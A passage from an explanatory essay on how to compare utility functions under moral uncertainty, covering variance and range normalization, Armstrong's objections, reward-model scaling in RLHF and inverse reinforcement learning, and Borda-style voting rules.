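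They also describe Meursault, who gives up his values one at a time. He decides that art has no value in itself, then that other people's welfare gives him no reasons, and finally that his own happiness doesn't matter. The natural account is that he sees less and less value in the world. But if the spread of value has to stay constant, each loss makes whatever remains more important, until the final step removes everything at once. Another of their characters, Beth, is certain that pleasure and accomplishment can't be compared if both are valuable. A statistical rule would still give her an exact exchange rate between a theory on which only pleasure counts and a theory on which only accomplishment does.

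These examples are convincing evidence against the claim that range or variance reveals how theories compare, but they don't count against using such a rule when an agent has no comparison for it to contradict, as may well be the case with L and T.

### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose between the methods using the principle that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions, which they call "equal say". They want a rule for acting under uncertainty to be neutral about which theory is right. An agent very confident in any one theory should not regularly end up acting terribly by that theory's standards.

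Matching average and total utilitarianism in a world of one person fails this test, and so does matching them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Under either convention, one theory determines nearly every decision about population, even if the agent thinks the other is much more likely to be true. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conventions partisan and look for a scale that favours neither theory.

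In another of their examples, an agent is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views agree on the value of a life, as seems natural, lying has the higher expected value only if it saves more than about 10⁹⁴ lives. She then may not lie even to save billions, because of a view she gives one chance in a million.

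However, an agent can't be unfair to a theory in the way it can be unfair to a person. It can give Kantian ethics too little credence, but if a choice has low stakes according to Kantian ethics, the agent should presumably represent the stakes as low. Sepielli raised this difficulty for Lockhart's principle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues grant that equal say may have no bearing on how theories really compare, although they disagree among themselves about that. They reply that equal say matters for the other two uses of a normalization. An agent may want to stop a hypothesis with a tiny credence and enormous stakes from controlling nearly all of its choices. And if no real comparison exists, the agent needs some principled scale to choose at all.

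The reply is strongest when there is no real way to compare the theories' stakes. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, it then makes no sense to say that one theory has higher stakes in general than another, so giving the theories equal say cannot ignore a true difference in stakes. The reply is much weaker if there is a real common scale and the agent knows it. An agent that rescales a theory then ignores part of what it believes is at stake, and wanting to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is not by itself a reason to do that.

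### Theories of different shapes

Giving theories equal say rules out some methods. On a top-heavy theory, most options are close to the best and a few are terrible. A bottom-heavy theory reverses this, with most options close to the worst and a few wonderful. Since the two are mirror images, an even-handed method should make the differences in value between options the same size on both.

Max-mean normalization does not treat a theory and its mirror image alike. Suppose a bottom-heavy theory gives 99 equally weighted options value 0 and one more value −100. The mean is −1, so the maximum exceeds it by 1. On the mirror-image, top-heavy theory, the odd option has value +100, the mean is 1, and the maximum exceeds it by 99. Dividing by these amounts makes the differences on the bottom-heavy theory 99 times as large as those on the top-heavy one. Mean-min normalization does the reverse. The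 other four methods treat the two theories alike.

Range normalization also has trouble comparing bipolar theories with outlier theories. A bipolar theory clusters options at two levels of value, with little difference within each group. For example, it might forbid violating rights and permit everything else. On an outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few rare ones are extremely good or extremely bad. Range normalization depends only on the values of each theory's best and worst options, so it makes the differences between ordinary options large on the bipolar theory and tiny on the outlier theory.

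Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with another case about Sophie. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. On the absolutist view, lying moves her from the top group of options to the bottom one, which is nearly the whole range. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving a family of four is worth only four parts in twenty billion of the utilitarian range. So under range normalization she should not lie. The advice would be the same if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent. For a family of four, it changes only if that credence is below about one in five billion.

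The rarer the extreme options are, the more variance normalization reduces the influence of the absolutist view. Suppose one option in a million lies at one of the utilitarian extremes and the rest hardly differ. The utilitarian standard deviation is then about ten million lives. If the absolutist view forbids half of all options, its range is two standard deviations, so lying counts the same as 20 million lives instead of 20 billion. With 1 per cent credence in absolutism, Sophie should lie to save a little over 200,000 people, but not to save her family. The mean absolute difference, which doesn't square the gaps between options, lowers the threshold to about 400 people. Sophie's case is therefore a good argument against range normalization, but it supports variance normalization only if extreme options carry almost no weight.

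Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that examples do not settle the choice among the three methods they introduced. The mean absolute deviation from the median gives less weight to bipolar theories than variance and the mean absolute difference do. The mean absolute difference gives top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories slightly more weight, relative to outlier theories, than variance does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuition about which of these results is right.

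Another advantage of variance over range is that it can be used to normalize some unbounded theories. Total utilitarianism has no best or worst possible world, because adding a happy or miserable life always makes a world better or worse. Its range across all possible worlds is infinite, so range normalization cannot be applied. MacAskill and colleagues note that its variance can still be finite if the weights on extreme options fall quickly enough.

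### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a more general argument that starts from a uniform function, which assigns every option the same value. Such a function has no influence on the choice, because it adds the same constant to every option's total. Multiplying any other function by 0.1, then 0.01 and so on brings it ever closer to a uniform one and gradually removes its influence. They therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform function.

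With two options, A and B, we can plot each utility function as a point on a graph. A function that gives A the value −4 and B the value 1 is the point (−4, 1), and one that gives them 3 and 4 is the point (3, 4). The uniform functions form the diagonal line on which both coordinates are equal. The point (−4, 1) is 5/√2, or about 3.54, from that line, and (3, 4) is 1/√2, or about 0.71, from it. Until we rescale them, the first function has five times as much influence as the second.

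With n options a function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform functions are still a straight line. The squared distance from (u₁, …, uₙ) to the uniform point (c, …, c) is

(u₁ − c)² + … + (uₙ − c)².

This sum is smallest when c is the mean, μ. The distance to the nearest uniform function is therefore

√((u₁ − μ)² + … + (uₙ − μ)²) = √n·σ.

The paper equates the distance with σ itself, but the missing factor √n is the same for every theory and makes no difference. For L, whose values are 10, 8 and 0, the nearest uniform function gives every option 6, and the distance is √56, or about 7.48, which is √3 times the standard deviation of 4.32. Giving all theories the same distance gives them the same standard deviation and variance. If we also subtract each function's mean, its values become z-scores, which statisticians often use to compare quantities measured in different units.

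The result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If we instead add up the absolute gaps between the function and a uniform one with value c, the total is smallest when c is the median, which is 8 for L. Equal distance then means equal mean absolute deviation from the median. If we count only the largest gap, it is smallest when c is halfway between the best and worst values, which is 5 for L. The distance is then half the range, so the argument supports range normalization.

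An infinite family of other distances lies between these two, each with its own normalization. Straight-line distance is the only one in the family that treats all directions in the space alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not think this establishes variance normalization, and they acknowledge that the preference for it may be a matter of mathematical taste. But they think the argument rules out max-mean and mean-min, which correspond to no natural distance.

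### The power to change a decision

The other formal argument from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues uses the idea of voting power. A voter's power is the probability of casting the deciding vote when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Theories have credences instead of single votes, so they ask what happens when a theory gains a tiny amount of credence, starting from ignorance about how the rest is divided.

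Let S be the agent's weighted sum, and suppose it ranks option B above option A, while the theory u ranks A above B by d. Giving u a small extra credence p replaces S with (1 − p)·S + p·u, which reverses the ranking only if B's lead on S is smaller than p·d/(1 − p). Since p is tiny, this requires a near tie. If the possible leads are spread smoothly, the probability of such a near tie is proportional to p·d. Summed over all pairs of options, the probability of changing the decision is proportional to u's mean absolute difference. If theories should have an equal chance of being decisive, we should therefore equalize their mean absolute differences.

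But being decisive matters more in some choices than in others. A utilitarian cares much less about deciding whether someone suffers a pinprick than about deciding whether a million people die. Each reversal from B to A is worth d on u, so its expected benefit is proportional to p·d × d, or p·d². The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is always twice the variance. On T, for example, the gaps between the three options are 400, 600 and 1000. Their squares sum to 1,520,000, and dividing by 9 gives 168,889, the variance of T. Equalizing the expected benefit therefore means equalizing variance.

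Measuring the benefit on u requires a unit for u, which the normalization is meant to provide. The paper therefore requires the benefit to be measured on the same scale the agent uses to choose. Under that requirement, variance normalization is the only method that gives every theory the same expected benefit.

The proof assumes that the agent's initial ignorance treats all options symmetrically, and that the chance of one option being available doesn't depend on which others are. Real choices are rarely like that. For example, an option to lie usually comes with an option to tell the truth. Still, variance is the only method that some version of each argument supports, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find those versions the most natural. They conclude that variance is the best statistical method, but do not claim that statistical methods are better than other approaches.

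### Armstrong's contrary verdict

Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three philosophers but came to a different view. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that the work "failed" in a certain sense, because no method was clearly superior to the others in every way. He compares five of the methods, omitting deviation from the median, and applies them to an agent's policies, which are plans for what to do in every situation.

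| Property | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives u and −u the same scale | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores duplicate options | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ignores irrelevant details of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Listing an option twice can change the choice in the town example. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, Serve and Mix tie under max-mean. If the agent lists Serve twice, because it could pay the town by cheque or by transfer, s falls to about 0.0046 and Serve wins. If it lists Expand twice instead, s rises to about 0.0138 and Mix wins. Under variance normalization, s differs much less between the two cases, at about 0.0101 in the first and 0.0107 in the second. MacAskill and colleagues answer that two versions of an option should share its weight, so that splitting it changes nothing. This works once the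 agent has settled the weights, but the agent then needs a reason for choosing them.

Armstrong worries more about irrelevant details. Suppose an agent will see the result of a coin toss and then choose between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. On heads the choice matters only on theory A, and on tails only on theory B. The agent has four policies, and the two theories have equal variance over them. Now suppose that on tails the agent will also see whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with equal probability. The star matters on neither theory, but the agent's policies can now depend on its colour. A random policy will often choose well for one colour and badly for the other, which puts its expected value on B halfway between the best and the worst. This halves B's variance, so normalizing by variance raises B's weight by about 41 per cent. The best, worst and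 average policies are as good as before, so methods that use only those are unaffected.

Range is the only method in the table with all three properties, but Armstrong finds it odd that an agent's weights should depend on the worst it could possibly do, and he suspects that this would leave the agent open to extortion. Range is also harder to compute than variance, according to a reply to his essay, because finding the extremes means searching through every possible policy, whereas an agent can estimate a variance by sampling.

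Armstrong favours max-mean. An agent that didn't know its utility function could do no better than choose a policy at random, which would give it the mean on average. If it learned the function, it could choose the best policy and get the maximum. The difference is the value of learning the function. In the town example, this is 4 points if L is right and about 533 lives if T is right, and max-mean treats these gains as equal.

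He extends this reading in *normalising utility as willingness to pay*. Max-mean measures what an agent would pay to take control from a random process, and range measures what it would pay to take control from an enemy with exactly opposite preferences. The mean absolute difference is the average amount it would pay to exchange the worse of two random outcomes for the better. Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squares of utilities. The willingness-to-pay interpretation gives max-mean a rationale for treating top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories differently, since choosing well gains little over chance when most options are close to the best. But max-mean measures what control is worth on each theory, and equalizing that value doesn't obviously give the theories equal influence.

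In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong came to doubt the random policy. It isn't clear what choosing at random means when one option branches into twenty later choices and another into none, and a random policy may include options that are absurd under every hypothesis. He proposed replacing the random policy with a "random dictator", which picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its credence and then does what is best under it. The agent divides each utility function by the gap between its best value and its expected value under this dictator.

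In the town example, at credences of 0.95 and 0.05, the dictator chooses Serve 95 per cent of the time and Expand otherwise. The gap is 0.5 points on L and 950 lives on T, so s is about 0.0005, a nineteenth of its value under range normalization. The credences count twice, once in setting the scale and once in the weighted sum. The agent therefore acts as if it used range normalization with odds on T of 1 to 361 instead of 1 to 19. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the double counting makes the agent choose Serve instead of Mix. Armstrong noticed this problem himself, but the fixes he considered had other problems.

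All the methods agree in one special case. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, considers two functions that, once suitably rescaled, assign the same set of values to the options in a different order. L and T would be such a pair if Mix created 800 lives instead of 400. With lives counted in hundreds, the values would be 10, 8 and 0 on L and 0, 8 and 10 on T, and every method in the list would give s = 0.01. Armstrong argues that the agent can then treat its uncertainty as being about which option leads to which value on a single function, which ordinary expected value can handle. Cotton-Barratt replied that this seemed to get something for nothing, and suspected a hidden assumption in how Armstrong matched up the options. Armstrong answered that any other matching leads to the same recommendation. That answers the worry about matching, but a sceptic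 can still deny that two theories have equal stakes just because they have the same pattern of values.

Johan Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization and other rules that avoid real comparisons can prescribe a series of choices that is worse on every theory the agent believes possible. This can happen when the agent sets a new scale for each choice. Suppose it has equal credence in three theories and receives three offers in turn. Each offer gains 1 unit on two of the theories and loses 3 on the other, which is a different theory each time. Since the only options are to accept or refuse, every statistical method makes the gap between them the same size on all three theories, so the two gains outweigh the one loss. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up 1 unit worse off on every theory. It would have refused them all if it had kept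 the original units throughout.

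## Reading the scale from human choices

Statistical rules set the exchange rate between L and T from the pattern of each function's values, without evidence of how much those values matter to anyone. People's choices may supply such evidence. An agent that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions always takes the better of two options, however much better it is. Real people sometimes take the worse one, and they seem to do so less often when the difference is large. If so, an observer could estimate the size of the difference from how often people choose the worse option.

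Most work of this kind uses the noisy-rationality model, which machine-learning researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. It makes a person's probability of choosing option x proportional to

exp(β·u(x)),

where u is the person's utility function and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the person always picks the best option. With only two options, the odds on A against B are

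P(A)/P(B) = exp(β·(u(A) − u(B))),

so the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in utility.

Suppose donors can pay for a project that makes one new happy life possible or one that makes two possible, and they choose the second 88 per cent of the time. The odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3, whose natural logarithm is about 2. So β times the value of the extra life is about 2. The extra life could be worth 2 units to people with a β of 1, or 200 units to people with a β of 0.01. Observing more choices between one life and two would make the estimate of the product more precise, but it would not tell us β or the value of the extra life separately.

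Researchers often set β to 1. This defines the unit as the difference in utility that multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

| How often people choose the better option | Odds | Difference in utility if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 2 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.9 |

### The unit of a trained reward model

Chatbot developers use the same model when they train on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, which scores answers so that differences in score predict the comparisons. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard Bradley-Terry version, in which each answer i has a positive strength pᵢ and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength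 as e to the power of a score gives the two-option formula above with β equal to 1. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, judges should prefer it 88 per cent of the time.

The same formula follows from a model of noise. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), each answer has a hidden reward, which the judge sees with random noise drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The judge picks whichever answer looks better. A reward model therefore measures value in multiples of the noise, and noisier judges make every difference look smaller. For the simulated judges in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so judges who were right 90 per cent of the time would be right only 75 per cent.

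This is rarely a problem with a single reward model. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that only the ratio between the scale of the reward and the strength of the penalty affects the result. Developers can tune that ratio without knowing how much a point of reward is worth. But the worth of a point does matter when developers add the scores of two reward models, or when an agent averages over several candidate reward functions.

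### Averaging over reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed starting with a prior over reward functions and updating it on each action the expert takes. They made the probability of an action proportional to exp(α·Q*), where Q* is the total reward expected from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. Here α plays the role of β, and they describe it as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They acknowledge that the observer should be uncertain about α too, but treat it as fixed for simplicity.

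Ramachandran and Amir then prove that an agent uncertain between reward functions loses least, in expectation, if it follows the policy that is best for their average. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its expected value equals its value under the average reward. Choosing a policy this way is MEC with reward functions as the value hypotheses, so the result depends on each function's scale.

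The prior and α together set the scale. Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors, including one that is flat between a minimum and a maximum reward, one that is flat without limits, and bell-shaped ones for problems in which most states have almost no reward. The choice matters most when the expert never errs. Suppose someone picks A over B in all ten trials. With β at 1, a difference of 5 units would produce that record about 93.5 per cent of the time, and a difference of 5 million units would produce it practically every time. The record is therefore only about 1.07 times as likely under the larger difference. Perfect consistency rules out small differences, but any upper limit has to come from the prior. The unlimited flat prior may leave no upper limit, because all rewards above a certain size make the record about equally likely.

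*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to people who write reward functions. In its example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that she expects to travel over grass and dirt, but the robot meets lava, which she forgot to mention. The robot treats her written reward as evidence of what she wanted. It assumes she was more likely to write a reward that would produce good behaviour, judged by her true reward, in the places she had in mind. The probability is proportional to exp(β × the expected true reward of that behaviour). In the paper's approximate method, the robot behaves as if it had watched Alice drive the route β times. Since no terrain she considered contained lava, rewards that penalize lava explain her design as well as rewards that don't.

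Maximizing expected reward would reduce this uncertainty to an average, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw sample reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't affect the decision under expected value, but it can change the decision under this method. Suppose action 1 beats action 2 by 8 on one sample and loses by 1 on the other. If the robot gives action 2 the value 0 on both samples, the worst result of action 1 is −1, so it takes action 2. If it gives action 1 the value 0 on both, the worst result of action 2 is −8, so it takes action 1.

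The samples therefore need a common zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three: the robot's starting state, the average conditions it would have met in the training environment, and a quantity that roughly reflects how much reward is available across all possible routes. The training average worked best in their preliminary comparison, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Using the training average, the robot reliably avoided lava in simple simulated worlds. But all three methods shift the reward functions without rescaling them. A sample with weights ten times as large has losses ten times as large, so it will more often be the worst case the robot plans for. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment and the robot maximizes expected reward over the resulting posterior.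 Maximizing expected reward doesn't require a common zero, but it still requires a common unit.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the approach to almost anything a person might do around a robot. It treats comparing two routes, demonstrating one, pushing the robot's arm, giving an instruction and switching the robot off as noisily rational choices, each from some set of options. A person who switches the robot off, for example, could instead have done nothing. Each observation has its own β, so to combine a demonstration with a comparison, the robot needs to know how reliable people are at each.

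They also derive β by imagining a person who settles for an expected reward that falls short of the best by some amount ε. Among all patterns of choice with that shortfall, the noisily rational one has the greatest entropy, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions. A larger ε gives a smaller β. But ε is itself an amount of reward. If we double both ε and every reward, β halves and the person's choices stay the same, so the derivation presupposes a scale and cannot supply one.

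In their experiments, Jeon and colleagues describe a reward by three weights on the colours of a map and require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. They justify this by noting that rescaling a reward function never changes the best behaviour, which is true for each function separately. But if an agent used the same rule to average over functions, the rule would be one more normalization, and the exchange rates it set between functions would change if someone measured one of the colours on a different scale.

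### What the choices can identify

Recent work has made the ambiguity between β and scale precise. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds it in games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a comparison gives information only about the product of attention and the difference in reward, plus any default tendency to favour one side. A Bayesian can put a prior on each factor, but those priors then determine how the product is split.

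Pitis asks what could justify the exponential formula. His main condition is that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. With at least three actions, this nearly determines the formula, though it does not fix the value of β. The odds on A against C must equal the odds on A against B times the odds on B against C, while the differences in value add up, and among increasing functions only exponentials turn sums into products. With just two options, the odds cannot be chained like this, so any increasing curve meets the condition. The choice of curve affects even the ratios between differences. A 99 per cent preference implies a difference 2.3 times as large as an 88 per cent preference does on the exponential formula, but only 2.0 times as large on a model with normally distributed noise.

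The set of options can also mislead an observer. Pitis describes eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Someone who treats the paraphrases as a single option may pick the distinct answer half the time and each paraphrase 5 per cent of the time. The standard formula converts the resulting 10 to 1 odds between the distinct answer and any one paraphrase into a utility difference of 2.3 units, even though the answers are equally good.

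Some noise is essential, though. Jeon and colleagues note that if β is infinite, a choice shows only that the chosen option was at least as good as the others. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) similarly finds that learning players' utilities from their responses to an adviser's recommendations becomes impossible as the players approach perfect rationality. With noisy players, the adviser can also relate the sizes of different utility gaps, because the gap from A to C must equal the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. This works within one person's utility function, but no such chain connects L and T unless some third function values what both of them value.

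### The case for a unit based on choices

An agent comparing L with T doesn't need to know β, because it needs only the ratio between their units. Suppose people choose a one-point improvement in the town's needs over no improvement 99 per cent of the time, and two new lives over one 88 per cent of the time. If β is 1, a point on L is worth 4.6 units and a life on T is worth 2, so s is about 0.43. If β is really 5, both figures are five times too large, but s is unchanged. With credences of 0.95 in L and 0.05 in T, the sums are 9.5 for Serve, 16.3 for Mix and 21.7 for Expand. The agent should therefore Expand, whereas under range normalization, with s at 0.01, it should Serve.

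This way of setting s has advantages over the statistical rules. It relies on evidence that could have turned out differently, and listing an option twice in the agent's own menu does not change s. It also handles Meursault better than variance normalization. As he gives up his values, he should choose more and more randomly, and an observer would infer a shrinking scale. If the two utilitarians who disagree about animals are equally consistent in their choices about humans, the method gives a human life the same value on both views, as intuition suggests.

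Everyday experience gives the idea some support. People waver between two similar jackets, but seldom between a mild inconvenience and a broken leg. According to *Time will tell* (2018), economists' standard models of noisy choice assume that a larger difference in utility makes people more likely to choose the better option, much as a larger difference in length or weight makes their judgments more accurate.

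The agent also has to decide whose choices should set s. Someone certain of L would be indifferent between one new life and two, so people with strong preferences about both the town and new lives accept neither L nor T. Their choices fit a third hypothesis on which both things matter, like the bridge hypothesis B that Tarsney's method would use. The agent could instead learn L's scale from people who accept L, and T's from people who accept T. Its estimate of s is then correct only if both groups have the same β. Otherwise, the agent has to multiply the estimate by the L group's β divided by the T group's β.

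### Noise that does not come from the stakes

The best evidence on how much β varies comes from a task with a known right answer. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the true differences, so the slope of each person's responses measures β directly. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six, so people facing identical differences can vary widely in consistency. But the task tests eyesight and attention rather than values, so we can't infer from it how much β varies in moral choices.

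A factor of six is enough to reverse the agent's decision. In the town example, Mix is the best option only when s is between 0.095 and 0.253, and the top of that range is less than three times the bottom. If people are six times as careful in choices about new lives as in choices about the town, the correct value of s is about 0.072 instead of 0.43, and the agent should Serve instead of Expand.

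People's consistency also depends on how easy the options are to tell apart. Nearly everyone offered one dollar or two takes two, while good doctors may divide almost evenly between two treatments for a dangerous disease. The model then assigns more value to the extra dollar than to the better treatment. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Both produce nearly even splits. If judges comparing two fluent reports miss a disastrous error in one, the reward model will learn that the error hardly matters.

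If attention varies between comparisons, the model can even get the order wrong. Suppose A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 88 per cent of the time, because B's advantage over C is obvious. The majority is right in every comparison, but in an example with these proportions, Xing shows that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A, because B's wide margin over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

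Xing also tested the model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. If each language model had a single score, the log odds would sum to zero around any cycle of comparisons, apart from chance. In 15,001 votes on 32 language models, the departures from zero were larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, and it could come from pooling different questions and voters rather than from uneven attention. So the result counts more against a single exact scale than against Bradley-Terry scores as a rough summary.

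Pooling donors' choices also makes an 88 per cent preference ambiguous. Each donor may choose two lives over one 88 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent of donors may always choose two lives and the other 12 per cent always choose one. In the second case, the fitted difference of 2 units measures disagreement between donors rather than the strength of anyone's preference.

Habit and skill affect the estimate too. In the experiment with the bars, looking at a bar for an extra second was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in accuracy, though people may look longer at the bar they are already inclined to choose. A reward model could perfectly fit a consistent liking for familiar formats, and would count it as value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies choosers who are still learning what is good for them. As they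 learn, they may choose more consistently, and an observer who assumes a fixed β would conclude that the stakes had risen.

Researchers have tried to correct for some of this. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a separate β. It first recovers only the product of β and the person's costs, then estimates β itself. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one comparison to the next, according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be. This can reduce the influence of biased answers, but only if we can judge their reliability without already knowing the true differences in value.

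Response times provide evidence beyond the choices themselves. *Time will tell* shows that, if response times meet a certain condition on their distribution, they reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the form of the noise. In Xing's data, people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so timing could help distinguish a close choice from a careless one. To turn seconds into a common unit for L and T, however, an observer would have to assume that a given difference in value speeds people up equally in both kinds of choice, which is the same assumption as the one about β, applied to time.

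### From two lives to a million

Even a perfect estimate of β would leave the problem of extrapolating from small stakes to large ones. The donors chose between one life and two, and the fitted value is 2 units per life. Since T counts each life equally, a million lives must be worth two million units.

| Difference in lives | Units at 2 per life | Predicted rate of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12% |
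| 2 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1000 | 2000 | 1 in a number with 869 digits |

Nobody could check the lower rows, because testing even the prediction for ten lives would take billions of choices, and people misread questions or press the wrong button far more often than once in 485 million attempts. If such mistakes make them choose wrongly 1 per cent of the time, however much is at stake, the fitted difference will never exceed 4.6 units. Fitting the value of a million lives directly from these choices would therefore give 4.6 units, less than a four-hundred-thousandth of the figure that T gives by extrapolation, and neither figure measures how much people care about a million lives.

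The donors' choices between one life and two fit other functions equally well. On one of them, each of the first ten lives is worth 2 units and further lives add nothing, so a million lives are worth 20 units. T values a million lives at two million units because it assumes that every life adds the same amount. That assumption is part of the hypothesis and doesn't come from the donors' choices, which determine only the value of the first life.

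Meeting the town's needs in full is worth 46 units on L. If the agent could create a million lives instead, it would do so at any credence in T above about 1 in 43,000. Even with a sixfold error in β, the lives would still be worth more than 300,000 units. Better measurement of small choices can decide between Serve and Expand when a thousand lives are at stake, but it can do little to limit an aggregative hypothesis's influence when the numbers are this large.

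## Bargaining and voting rules that need no common scale

An agent that can't find s, or doesn't trust its estimate, can use a rule that gives the same answer for every value of s. Such rules come from the study of how groups make decisions when members disagree. The agent treats its value hypotheses as voters or negotiators, and its credence in each one determines that hypothesis's share of the votes or its bargaining strength.

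### Voting by favourite and by rank

Under the My Favourite Theory rule, the agent does whatever is best on the hypothesis with the highest credence. In the town example that hypothesis is L, so the agent chooses Serve. T's units can't affect the choice, because the rule uses nothing from T.

However, MacAskill's objection about dividing credence among many similar theories applies here. If there are twenty slightly different accounts of what the town needs, each gets 4.75 per cent. T is then the favourite at 5 per cent, and the agent switches from Serve to Expand.

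The agent can avoid this problem by choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible, a rule called My Favourite Option. Serve is the best option on all twenty accounts of the town's needs, so it doesn't matter whether they count as one hypothesis or twenty. But both this rule and My Favourite Theory ignore how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare counts, 30 per cent that the welfare of pigs counts too but not that of clams, 10 per cent that all animals count, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. The pie is her favourite dish and the curry her least favourite. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which is permissible on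 the second and fourth views, and she has 50 per cent credence in those two combined. Yet by choosing the curry she would lose only a little pleasure and avoid everything that any of the four views treats as a serious wrong.

William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) proposes a credence-weighted version of the Borda count, which uses each theory's whole ranking. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option it beats and loses a point for every option that beats it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that theory and adds the results. In the town example, Serve scores 2 on L and −2 on T, so its total is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8. Mix totals 0 and Expand −1.8, so Serve wins. The rule's great advantage is that it works for theories that only rank options, such as the reading of Kant on which murder is worse than lying, but not by any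 particular amount.

The Borda rule's weakness is that second place always counts the same, however close it is to first. Mix scores 0 at every credence, so it could never win outright, even if it were worth 9.99 on L and 999 on T. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gives a version of the doctor's choice where this matters. The doctor can give a drug to one human, give it to two chimpanzees, or split it among all three. Splitting it achieves 99 out of a possible 100 if only humans matter, and 199 out of 200 if chimpanzees matter equally. Splitting is clearly the sensible choice, but if the doctor thinks the two views equally likely, all three options have the same Borda score.

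Ranks can also change when options are added. Suppose the agent could botch Expand in 37 ways, each slightly worse than Expand on both hypotheses but better than Mix on T. These options widen the gap in rank between Expand and Serve on T but not on L. Expand then beats Serve by 35.2 to 35.1, although the agent is still 95 per cent sure of L.

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, raises a more general difficulty for rules taken from voting. An election can require the same kind of ballot from everyone, but moral theories differ in structure. Some only sort options into permissible and impermissible. Others rank them, measure the differences between them, or allow infinite value, and common-sense morality may combine several of these structures in different areas. Reducing every theory to a ranking discards information that some supply, and requiring measured differences from all would mean inventing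 information that others lack. Tarsney tentatively favours aggregating in several stages as the least bad response.

MacAskill and colleagues also choose the rule according to the information available. They would use the Borda rule for theories that only rank options, and variance normalization for theories like L and T, which measure differences in units that can't be compared. This is a good answer to the doctor's case, but it means the town can't use the Borda rule to avoid choosing a normalization.

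### Bargaining from a fallback

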